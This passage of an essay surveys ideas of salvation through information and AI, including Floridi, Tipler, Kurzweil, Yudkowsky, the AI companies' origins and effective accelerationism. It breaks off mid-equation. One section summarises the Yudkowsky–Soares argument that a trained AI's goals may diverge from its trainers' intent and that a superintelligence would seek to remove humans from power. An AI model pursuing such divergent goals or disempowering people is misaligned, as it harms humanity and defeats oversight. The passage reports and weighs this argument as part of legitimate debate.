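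Floridi describes each of these as an *informational object*, an idea he takes from programming. Such an object combines data about a thing's state with the operations that determine how it behaves. His example is a pawn in chess. A player who has lost the wooden piece can use a bottle cap, because all that matters to the game is the pawn's colour, its position and the rules for moving it. Floridi's name for all informational objects taken together is the *infosphere*, which covers the whole of reality. He gives moral agents four principles, numbered from zero:

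- **0.** They ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
- **1.** They ought to prevent entropy.
- **2.** They ought to remove entropy.
- **3.** They ought to help informational objects, and the infosphere as a whole, to flourish.

Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction or corruption of things, or "any form of impoverishment of being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is different from entropy in physics, which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used in his ethics of information and which effective accelerationists use as the basis of their argument. It is also nearly the opposite of Shannon's entropy. Recording static over a symphony maximizes Shannon's entropy and is a clear example of what Floridi considers evil. In the 1999 paper *Entropy-based Information Ethics*, principle 3 was to increase the quantity of information as well as its quality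 and variety. Floridi's later version drops quantity and refers to preserving, cultivating and enriching.

Floridi's main argument concerns a child, Mary, who is born brain-dead. Most people feel that her body deserves respect, but theories that base respect on reason, feeling or life seem unable to explain why, because she has none of these. Floridi concludes that she deserves respect as an informational object. Himma answers that there are other explanations, such as the person she might have become, or the religious view that she lives on as a soul and that mistreating her body could harm her. Floridi's theory also cannot explain why people owe more to Mary's body than to a rock, since a rock is an informational object too. Himma would rather give up the intuition about Mary than accept duties to rocks, nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage.

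Himma also argues that nobody could break Floridi's principles, because he takes an informational object to be a set of statements that describe a thing, and burning a book does not destroy the truths about it. Floridi rejects that reading in *Information Ethics* (2008), a set of replies to other critics. He says that he means the things themselves, viewed in a certain way, much as a biologist can view people as primates without denying that they are other things too. This answers the objection, but the word "information" then adds little. If Floridi values things because they exist, he could have said so without mentioning data, and he accepts that his theory is fundamentally about being.

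The philosopher Philip Brey, in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008), criticises Floridi for making a human being as valuable as a vat of toxic waste, since both are equally informational objects. Floridi replies that all things can have some worth without having the same worth, just as all physical bodies have a size without being the same size. He adds that destroying something may even be a duty, as culling is in environmental ethics. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the human being ranks above the vat. To explain that, Floridi allows other, more human-centred values. *The value added of organized information* (2015) tries to rank things within the theory by their level of organisation, from matter through life and minds to civil society and cultural heritage. This ranking still needs a reason why organisation is good, given that harmful things such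 as the smallpox virus are also well organised.

Brey would rather give up the claim that everything has worth of its own. He argues that people could respect rocks and works of art for what these mean to humanity, as they respect a colleague's keepsake for the colleague's sake. Floridi answers that the burden of proof lies on those who exclude things from respect, because people have so often been wrong to exclude others, such as slaves and women. But those exclusions were wrong because the people excluded could suffer from them, and lint cannot suffer. The disagreement stems from a view Floridi shares with Plato and Spinoza, that whatever exists is good simply because it exists. This view leaves no gap between "is" and "ought", but Floridi gives people who don't already hold it little reason to accept it.

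Floridi's ethics requires very different conduct from Harari's commandments. For a Dataist, the greatest sin is to block the flow of data. Floridi, however, considers hacking wrong even when the hacker makes no use of what he finds, and notes that withholding information can protect anonymity and fair treatment. He ranks his principles by how much blame breaking them deserves, so causing destruction is worse than failing to promote growth. He accepts that people will change the world, comparing them to gardeners, and has no objection in principle to cloning or genetically modified food, but he opposes making changes in ignorance of the consequences.

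He applied this to AI in 2008. As powerful artificial agents become more likely, he wrote, people have a growing duty of "care, foresight, prevention and even restraint", and perhaps they should never build certain machines. His example was an accident that September, when Google News picked up an undated copy of a 2002 article about United Airlines' risk of bankruptcy. Trading programs reacted, and the airline's shares fell from $12 to $3 before recovering most of the loss the same day. A person can therefore believe that everything is information and that information is good in itself, and still want AI developers to slow down.

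### Tipler's Omega Point

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, wants far more information processing than there is now. The theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg stressed that Tipler seriously defines life as an information process and a person as something that processes information and communicates by itself, so a computer could be both. Tipler believes that life in this sense must last until the end of time and that its knowledge must grow to infinity. He sets out the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007):

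1. Quantum mechanics does not allow information to disappear. From the exact state of the universe at a later time, one could in principle work out its state at an earlier time.
2. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly evaporate and that the information inside them is lost. They would have time to do this in a universe that expanded for ever, so the universe must stop expanding and collapse.
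3. A smaller region can hold less information. If horizons cut parts of the collapsing universe off from one another, this limit would force its entropy down to zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. There can therefore be no horizons, and everything must end in a single point, the Omega Point.
4. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless somebody steers it, so intelligent life must survive and do the steering.
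5. The collapse supplies unlimited energy. Life can use it to have infinitely many experiences before the end, although a clock of the ordinary kind would show that only a finite time had passed.

Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, had already presented the Omega Point theory as a model of an all-knowing, all-powerful personal God and argued that it suggests a future resurrection of the dead. He also insisted that the theory was ordinary physics, which evidence could refute.

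Tipler's theory requires the universe to collapse eventually, but in 1998 astronomers discovered that its expansion is speeding up. Tipler concedes that if the acceleration lasts for ever, intelligent life will die out and his theory is false. He argues that our descendants will convert ordinary matter into energy for fuel, and that this will weaken whatever drives the acceleration. This would have to happen everywhere, including regions that nobody from Earth could reach, so he infers that other civilisations must be doing the same there. The only reason to expect any of this is that the theory requires it. In 2024 and 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of millions of galaxies, produced hints that the acceleration is weakening, but weaker acceleration would not by itself make the universe collapse.

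Other steps in Tipler's argument are also doubtful. Many physicists, including Martin Rees, held that evaporating black holes do not destroy information, and Hawking gave up his claim that they do in 2004. Without that claim, nothing in the argument forces the universe to collapse. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the cosmologist George Ellis, who called Tipler's book on the subject a "masterpiece of pseudoscience". It also cites a 2000 argument by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with finite energy. If they are right, life in an ever-expanding universe cannot reach Tipler's infinity either.

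If Tipler's physics were correct, it would predict what will happen, and people would have no more need to work for the Omega Point than for gravity. The process he describes is also hard to admire. He expects intelligent life to take apart planets and stars, like "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain". Floridi would have to count this as entropy on the largest possible scale unless something better replaced what it destroyed, so the two men disagree about what the universe's inhabitants may do to it, even though both describe it as information. *Colonising the Galaxies*, a philosopher's critique of the theory, suggests that its main beauty is that "it promises to fulfill common human desires". One of these is the desire not to die, which infinite information would satisfy in Tipler's theory.

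### Lanier's criticism of cybernetic totalism

Harari had trouble pointing to living Dataists, but the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had reported in 2000 that he worked among people very like them. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called their outlook "cybernetic totalism" and listed six beliefs:

- Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
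- People are nothing more than such patterns.
- Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
- Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
- The rapid growth in computing power will make software better as well as faster.
- Computers will soon overwhelm people and transform life on Earth, perhaps around 2020.

His evidence was the conversation of friends and colleagues, and he admitted that they did not all think alike.

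Lanier accepted that things can be described as information, but he objected to treating a good metaphor as the only one. Seeing a person as a gene's way of copying itself can be illuminating, but that does not make it the truth about people. He was most stubborn in defending the reality of experience. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that experience is an illusion, Lanier replied that even an illusion is something somebody experiences. He pictured each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around whatever deserves rights and respect, and he left computers outside his own. He conceded that where to draw the circle is ultimately a matter of faith, which puts him in the same position as anyone who has to start from some value.

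Lanier also thought that the outlook did harm whether or not it was true, because people who believe a program is intelligent will adapt themselves to it. He wrote that Americans borrowed money they did not need because the programs that calculate credit ratings rewarded them for it, and so made themselves stupid to make the software look smart. On technical grounds, he saw no evidence that people could write software clever enough to design its own successors, and he expected programs to stay clumsy however fast the hardware became. AI systems now write and improve a great deal of software, which weakens his case against the forecast of a sudden transformation but has no bearing on whether experience matters.

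Ray Kurzweil, whose books Lanier had singled out, replied in Edge with *One Half an Argument*. He defends much of what Lanier attacked but agrees that subjective experience is real and important. So one of the best-known prophets of the singularity does not rank information above the people who experience it, and he promises them a better and much longer life.

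## Superintelligence as salvation, from Kurzweil to the AI companies

Ray Kurzweil bases his promise of a better and longer life on a forecast about computers. As an inventor in the 1970s, he concluded that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, and he began to chart how quickly the technologies behind them were improving. Kurzweil (2001) turned these charts into a general theory of history in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes what people would gain, above all control over their own deaths.

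### Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth

The argument has five steps:

1. An evolutionary process uses what it has already produced to make the next advance, so it speeds up. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution.
2. Every method of improvement reaches its limits, but engineers then find another. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by their speed per thousand dollars. He found exponential growth through five kinds of hardware, and the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001.
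3. Computers will therefore become powerful enough to run a mind, and studies of the brain will show engineers how to write one.
4. Machines that think faster than people will design still better machines.
5. People will merge with these machines, so they will share in the gains and not fall behind.

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the unit is a year of progress at the rate of 2000, then *T* years bring

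$$P(T)=\int_0^T 2^{t/10}\,dt=\frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/10}-1\right)$$

For the whole twenty-first century this comes to about 14,800 years of progress. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000, which results from applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460). A bigger problem than this difference is that progress has no agreed unit. Kurzweil counts "paradigm shifts", and the count depends on which inventions a person thinks are important, though his figures for computing speed are much firmer.

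Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth will stay finite. By "singularity" he means change so fast that people without machine enhancements could not follow it. He also wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it has the same shape everywhere once one rescales the axes. People in 1900 and in 2100 could both believe they were at the knee.

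Kurzweil expects genetics to slow and then reverse ageing, and nanotechnology to put microscopic robots in the bloodstream to repair the body. He says mortality will then be "in our own hands" and people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living for ever. He also thinks that a person is a pattern of information and could therefore move to a machine. But copying the pattern while the original person was still alive would produce two people with the same memories, and the original would still face death.

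Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, when he says "we'll be a million times more powerful" (AP, *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*). He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) finds the sequel thought-provoking but too idealistic about the ethical and social problems that such changes would bring.

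The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that nothing can grow exponentially for long in practice. Kurzweil replies that the physical limits on computation are so distant that growth can continue through this century. Even if he is right about computers, intelligence might not grow as fast as computing power. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes this objection using the example of chess programs. Over more than thirty years, their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially, but their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose almost linearly.

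The chess objection depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent, and it was enough to take the programs past every human player.

Medicine has followed Kurzweil's schedule less closely than computing has. At a 2003 conference, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that researchers had already done this in mice by blocking a gene, and that human drugs would be available in five to ten years. No such drug appeared in that time, and the weight-loss drugs that became popular in the 2020s work mainly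 by reducing appetite. Treatments for ageing are slow to test because researchers have to wait for people to age, while a company can double its stock of computers in a year.

### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic writing

Kurzweil took much of his vision from the roboticist Hans Moravec, one of Noble's modern examples. The religion scholar Robert Geraci calls their outlook "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, which include 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, extended the comparison to the resurrection of the dead. The main parallels are these:

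| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies make minds slow, forgetful and mortal |
| What will put it right | God, soon and by a fixed plan | Evolution through technology, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A universe full of thinking machines |
| The new body | A glorified, angelic body | A machine body, and later a virtual one |
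| The dead | God raises them | Advanced minds simulate them |

The last row matters personally to Kurzweil. His father died in 1970, and Kurzweil has kept boxes of his papers in the hope that an AI will one day use them to re-create his father.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also find a similar order of events in Revelation and Moravec's predictions. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world. Moravec expects robots to give people a comfortable life on Earth before minds leave biology behind.

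Geraci thinks the modern beliefs result from the older ones, and he offers Japan as a contrast. Shinto finds spiritual power in objects as well as people, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, priests often performed rituals for them. Japanese writers on robotics welcomed robots into society without hoping to escape into them. This supports Noble's view that the idea of technological salvation is a Western inheritance more than it supports Epstein's view that the idea comes from a universal fear of death. But the contrast has weakened. In 2024 Masayoshi Son, the Japanese founder of the investment company SoftBank, told shareholders he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. Kurzweil's inheritance was mixed too. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, sent him to a Unitarian church that studied a different religion every six months, and he describes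 the religion he was raised in as "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts resemble religious prophecies but rest on different evidence. In his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci grants that the two argue from measured trends, which he finds more promising than a vision in the night. He remains doubtful, partly because no apocalyptic prophecy has yet come true. That objection assumes that their forecasts belong with prophecies. Other projections of measured trends have a mixed but much better record, so the objection is weaker if the forecasts belong with those.

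Dates alone do not distinguish a forecast from a prophecy, since prophets give them too. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by 1844, and when the last date passed, some of his followers decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven. A forecaster can similarly rescue a failed prediction by grading it generously. Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct, while volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of a sample true. But Kurzweil's claims are specific enough for other people to grade.

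Kurzweil's sceptics have also made testable predictions. Geraci reports that most contributors to a 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. In 2018 Geraci doubted that Kurzweil's work at Google, where his team wrote software to suggest email replies, was a step towards godlike machines. Language models, which developed from the same basic technique of predicting words, have since solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks far better than "centuries", which shows that a forecast can be reasonable even if it resembles a religious promise.

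Geraci found stronger evidence that these ideas affected publicity and policy than that they affected research. Kurzweil testified to Congress in favour of a 2003 law on nanotechnology, and Congress doubled its spending, though many scientists and companies wanted the money too. Google helped to fund Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded on a NASA campus and which drew more than 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind. But when he visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's old university, many people told him that they had never discussed these ideas. He concluded that the ideas did not affect the details of robotics research.

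### Yudkowsky's plan to reach the singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, is a much more direct example of how such a hope can govern what someone does. He got his idea of the singularity from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected it to come when technology created minds greater than human ones (*Technological Singularity*, 1993). Yudkowsky later wrote that his version of the singularity "has little to do with Moore's Law", the trend in computer chips on which Kurzweil relied. He was interested in an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI improves its own design, uses its greater intelligence to improve it again, and soon surpasses human intelligence.

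In *Sites*, an announcement he sent to a mailing list at 17, Yudkowsky (1996) gave readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, takes this to mean that superintelligence had become the goal rather than a tool. The word "interim" complicates that reading, because Yudkowsky did not claim to know what was ultimately good and wanted to create a mind that could find out.

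*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) comes closer than almost any other text about technology to Tillich's ultimate concern, which demands total surrender. In it, Yudkowsky describes his conversion. When he read a sentence about the singularity in a book by Vinge, he thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." At first he was sure that superintelligent beings, which he called Powers, would be ethical and would therefore make him one of them. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but thought they might take humans apart for their atoms, and he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race.

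He defended this with an argument that was meant to work whatever the odds:

1. Either human life has meaning or it does not, and either the Powers will upgrade humans or humans will die.
2. Humanity will certainly die out within a billion years anyway, and its death would be less terrible if it gave birth to something greater.
3. Some generation will have to choose between the singularity and extinction, so there is no reason to put the choice off.

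He wrote that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities varied between 0 and 90 per cent. The argument is weak because it treats the odds as fixed. If people can make a good outcome more likely by taking longer, they have an excellent reason to delay the choice.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the belief into a plan of action. He proposed to build a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the core program as free software, and companies would build an industry on it. The plan called for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians". He was ready to fight AI regulation and to evade it if it passed, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China.

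Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology could sterilise the Earth. He thought only a superintelligence could prevent this, so AI had to come first. His upbringing made him unlikely to favour regulation. In Read the Sequences' *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls his father saying that under the present system the authorities would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. In July 2000 he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute to develop the superintelligence.

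Yudkowsky did not want people to see any of this as religion. When a correspondent joked that believers should call themselves "Eliezerarians", he replied, "This is not a cult" (*Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, 2000). *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) required members of the movement to treat the singularity as a natural event, "something really cool that happens when we press a button", and told anyone who identified it with Armageddon to keep quiet about it. Yudkowsky excluded the supernatural but kept much of what people hope to get from it. Another principle, which he named "Apotheosis", held out the possibility of endless life and growth for every human being.

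### Why Yudkowsky turned against building it

Yudkowsky also expressed a doubt in the *Principles*, which he revised in 2001. He had once been sure that superintelligence would bring superior ethics, and that these would look like kindness and love. He still thought the first claim was probably true, but he now marked the second "unknown". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated the AI's benevolence as a problem for its designers. Their decisions would partly determine how an AI's psychology differed from a human's, so the odds were no longer fixed and the 1998 argument for haste lost its main support.

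In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date his full change of mind to between 2000 and 2003. By the end, he no longer believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and then do it. He came to see intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, whatever that goal is. Improving a chess program, for example, makes it better at winning but does not make it consider whether to let a child win. An AI would care about people only if its makers had found a way to make it care. He decided that he did not know how to do this and had been working towards a disaster.

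For most of the next two decades his institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a solution. It didn't find one, while companies built ever stronger systems. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which governments should be willing to enforce by bombing a data centre. He and his colleague Nate Soares gave their reasons at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

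- Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers.
- The goals may differ greatly from what the trainers wanted. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans invented contraception.
- Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so a superintelligence would have reason to remove humans from power.
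- People would lose that conflict, and they could not learn from the mistake and try again.

Critics mostly dispute the second and fourth points. They argue that training may produce goals close enough to the intended ones, and that if AI improves gradually, developers can find faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a method that works on a system too weak to take over has not been tested on one that could. The disagreement is about how training generalises, and neither side needs a religious premise to make its argument.

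Yudkowsky's change since his youth shows most clearly in his attitude to government. In 1999 he planned to evade the law to prevent extinction. In 2026 a man who had cited his influence allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that Yudkowsky responded that "only law can prevent extinction".

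Yudkowsky did not give up hope of salvation through AI. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the same community, told Religion News Service that he is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". He still thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could give people immensely long and good lives. But he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do by default, and he was no longer willing to sacrifice humanity to it. Whether someone who hopes for salvation through AI tries to speed up or slow down its development therefore depends on their other beliefs. In Yudkowsky's case, these were arguments he could examine and reject.

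### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Yudkowsky's warnings helped to create the AI companies he now wants to stop. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him around 2001 that human-level AI was likely within a few decades. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel had started. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first major investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

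Altman himself connected Yudkowsky to OpenAI in a 2023 social media post, writing that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding, and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman had some reason to tease Yudkowsky, who had already said that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. But the claim fits what Altman wrote before the company existed. In February 2015 he described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email, later made public in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

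This is the same reasoning as in Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, that something dangerous is coming anyway, so the right people must get there first. The danger is now a rival company instead of nanotechnology. The physicist Max Tegmark told AP that the heads of the four big American AI companies resemble prophets who tell the same story, "that I have to do it and nobody else".

Anthropic began with a similar argument in 2021. Religion News Service reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought the company focused too little on safety. Many of the founders and several early funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, led the first large investment. He had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky in 2009, and had also invested in DeepMind.

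Through these links, a small community's ideas about superintelligence reached people with money and technical skill years before AGI was a respectable aim. The links don't show that the founders shared a faith, since Legg took a forecast from Kurzweil, Altman took a warning from Yudkowsky, and Tallinn found a reason to fund safety research and to invest in the companies he feared. According to Religion News Service, the science writer Adam Becker argues that people who predict doom from superintelligence serve the same interests as those who promise that it will solve everything. OpenAI's history partly supports him, since it shows that a warning about a powerful technology also advertises its power. But the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky wants would end the companies' main business.

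### What people in the industry believe

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever told a group of researchers in the summer of 2023 that OpenAI would "definitely" build a bunker before it released AGI. Some of them took this as a metaphor, but others told Hao that he often mentioned the bunker. One researcher said that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that AGI would bring about "a rapture", and that they meant this literally.

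In November 2023 Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, which put the company and his own position at risk. Taking that risk could suggest that he was acting on his beliefs, but his written complaints to the board were mainly that Altman lied and set executives against one another. He also changed sides within days, when the company seemed about to collapse. In 2024 he left and founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Forgoing revenue is better evidence of conviction than a chant or an effigy, though it did not make him poor, because investors gave the firm billions of dollars.

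Such hopes are older than the present boom. In a 2001 interview, a programmer who called himself "Reason" told Stef Aupers, "Everybody who wants to become a god will become a god!" In The Immanent Frame, Aupers distinguishes this confidence from the awe, a mixture of fear and fascination, that others felt towards their own software. He explains the awe using the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's theory that people turn to magic where they can neither understand nor control what they depend on. Aupers's interviews predate ChatGPT, so talk of gods in Silicon Valley cannot be only marketing for today's AI.

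Some technologists now describe AI in explicitly religious terms. Metz interviewed several for the *New York Times* in May 2026, and New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) reproduces part of his article. Jeremy Nixon, 33, co-founded AGI House, a shared home in San Francisco whose early gatherings drew many founders and researchers of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Metz that his generation grew up on books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and had found in AI something more real than God and far more powerful. He expected it to "achieve the outcomes that many religions claim their deities would be able to achieve", starting with cures for diseases, and compared it to the Second Coming. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, said people speak "matter-of-factly" of building a machine God and are not joking.

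By contrast, Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in her 2026 essay *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* that "building God" is a running joke at parties and that "No one I have met means it literally". She also rejects the idea that AI researchers are filling a gap that religion left. In her view, the work brings researchers close to old questions about what people are and what comes after them, and many feel they lack the vocabulary to answer. She has begun attending churches and synagogues herself, and she prays, but she has not yet had a clear reply.

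Balwit and Krishnan may disagree less than they seem to. Balwit denies that anyone thinks they are making something supernatural. Nixon doesn't think he is either, since his god is a machine that cures diseases, and a person can sincerely expect such a machine. The two accounts differ over how seriously people take the comparison to a god, and a few interviews and one insider's party conversations are not enough to establish how many take it seriously. Balwit works for a company that would look alarming if its staff believed they were creating a deity, while Metz was looking for striking statements to set against the pope's warnings about AI.

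Neither account shows that belief decides what gets built. Nixon himself told Metz that people still control AI and use it for ordinary ends, such as making a profit or solving a math problem. Balwit does connect faith with decisions, but she worries that the laboratories have too little religion. She fears that people making unprecedented choices will trust their own judgment too much, and she values religion because it treats pride as a sin.

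### Amodei's objection to religious language

Amodei has rejected religious ways of thinking about both the benefits and the dangers of AI. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he complained that some leaders of AI companies talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and he called it dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. He objected partly because he did not think companies should shape the world by themselves. In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, he also criticized quasi-religious thinking about AI's risks. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the loudest in 2023 and 2024, and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

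The future Amodei describes is nonetheless close to Kurzweil's. In his 2024 essay, he suggests that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, defeat most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. AP cites the essay's closing passage as an example of religious language, although the passage mentions no god and includes the condition "if all of this really does happen". Amodei also gives reasons to expect less than a singularity. Experiments on cells and patients take time however clever the experimenter is, some data do not exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly. These limits make his forecast easier to check than a promise that a greater mind will solve everything. The same limits disrupted Kurzweil's timetable for medicine.

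We can infer little about Amodei's conduct from his choice of words. He and his colleagues gave up senior posts at OpenAI over their concerns, which is evidence that the concerns were sincere, but they then founded a competitor that has made them very rich. Anthropic says it builds the technology it warns about because powerful AI is coming regardless, and it is better to have developers who care about safety in the lead. A person can accept this argument without any thought of salvation, since it requires only a forecast and a distrust of one's rivals. It would be just as convenient for an executive who cared only about market share.

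## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

Effective accelerationists, who call their movement e/acc, think the greater danger is not AI itself but that people will be too frightened to build it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, said AI was dangerous and that they should build it because somebody else would. An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, announced the movement in May 2022. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, he later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, many of whose members worry about AI.

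Jezos's co-founder, also anonymous, went by bayeslord. DT Next's *The Automation Race* quotes one founder's wish for "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their online profiles. In December 2023 *Forbes* compared voice recordings and identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

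### The argument in the founders' *Notes*

In July 2022 Verdon and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they called a "physics-first view" of the movement. Its main argument has five steps:

1. When an outside source of energy drives matter, the matter adapts to capture more *free energy*, which is energy that can do work, and to turn it into heat. The founders take this idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it *dissipative adaptation*. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better.
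2. Life is a result of this process. An organism that copies itself leaves more bodies to consume energy, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, because an animal that notices patterns can find more resources.
4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism sends the resources to those that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
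5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The founders value the growth of civilisation and intelligence above all, and they expect minds to leave biological bodies and spread to the stars. They describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and they call the end point of that process the technocapital singularity. Verdon has described the movement on Twitter as "a form of spirituality" and has also said there that it is "not a cult".

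The phrase "technocapital singularity" comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described capitalism as an intelligence that was assembling itself and using people as its material. The *Notes* credit him in a footnote with the idea in the fourth step. Writers around Land also coined *hyperstition*, a term Verdon often uses, for an idea that becomes real because people believe it.

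Land did not expect the process to go well for people. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in his 1994 essay "Meltdown". He later moved to Shanghai and argued against democracy and equality. The left-wing accelerationists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams instead hoped to use technology to move beyond capitalism. Verdon and bayeslord kept Land's account of capitalism but made it optimistic. The New Atlantis reports an informal Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right.

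Verdon said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that physics makes a "better and grander" future statistically likely. England's theory is the only evidence he and bayeslord offer for the first step of their argument, on which the other steps depend.

### What England's theory says

*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) presents a theory of which arrangement a collection of particles is likely to end up in when something keeps pushing it. The theory has two main conditions. The particles must be in contact with a *heat bath*, meaning surroundings large enough to absorb heat without changing temperature. They must also receive work from a separate outside source, such as light, lightning or regular shaking.

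They started from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. When billiard balls roll across a table, friction eventually stops them and warms the cloth. The reverse could happen in principle, with the warm cloth pushing the balls back to where they started, but it is extremely unlikely. Crooks showed that if a process releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, its reverse is $e^{-Q/T}$ times as probable, in units where Boltzmann's constant is one.

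Now suppose that a system starts in state *A* and could end in either *B* or *C* after a fixed time. By comparing the two cases, Perunov and his co-authors obtained

$$\ln\frac{\pi(A\to B)}{\pi(A\to C)}=\ln\frac{\Omega_B}{\Omega_C}+\ln\frac{\pi(B\to A)}{\pi(C\to A)}+(\Psi_B-\Psi_C)-(\Phi_B-\Phi_C)$$

where $\pi(A\to B)$ is the probability of going from *A* to *B*. If the right-hand side is positive, *B* is the likelier outcome. It has four terms:

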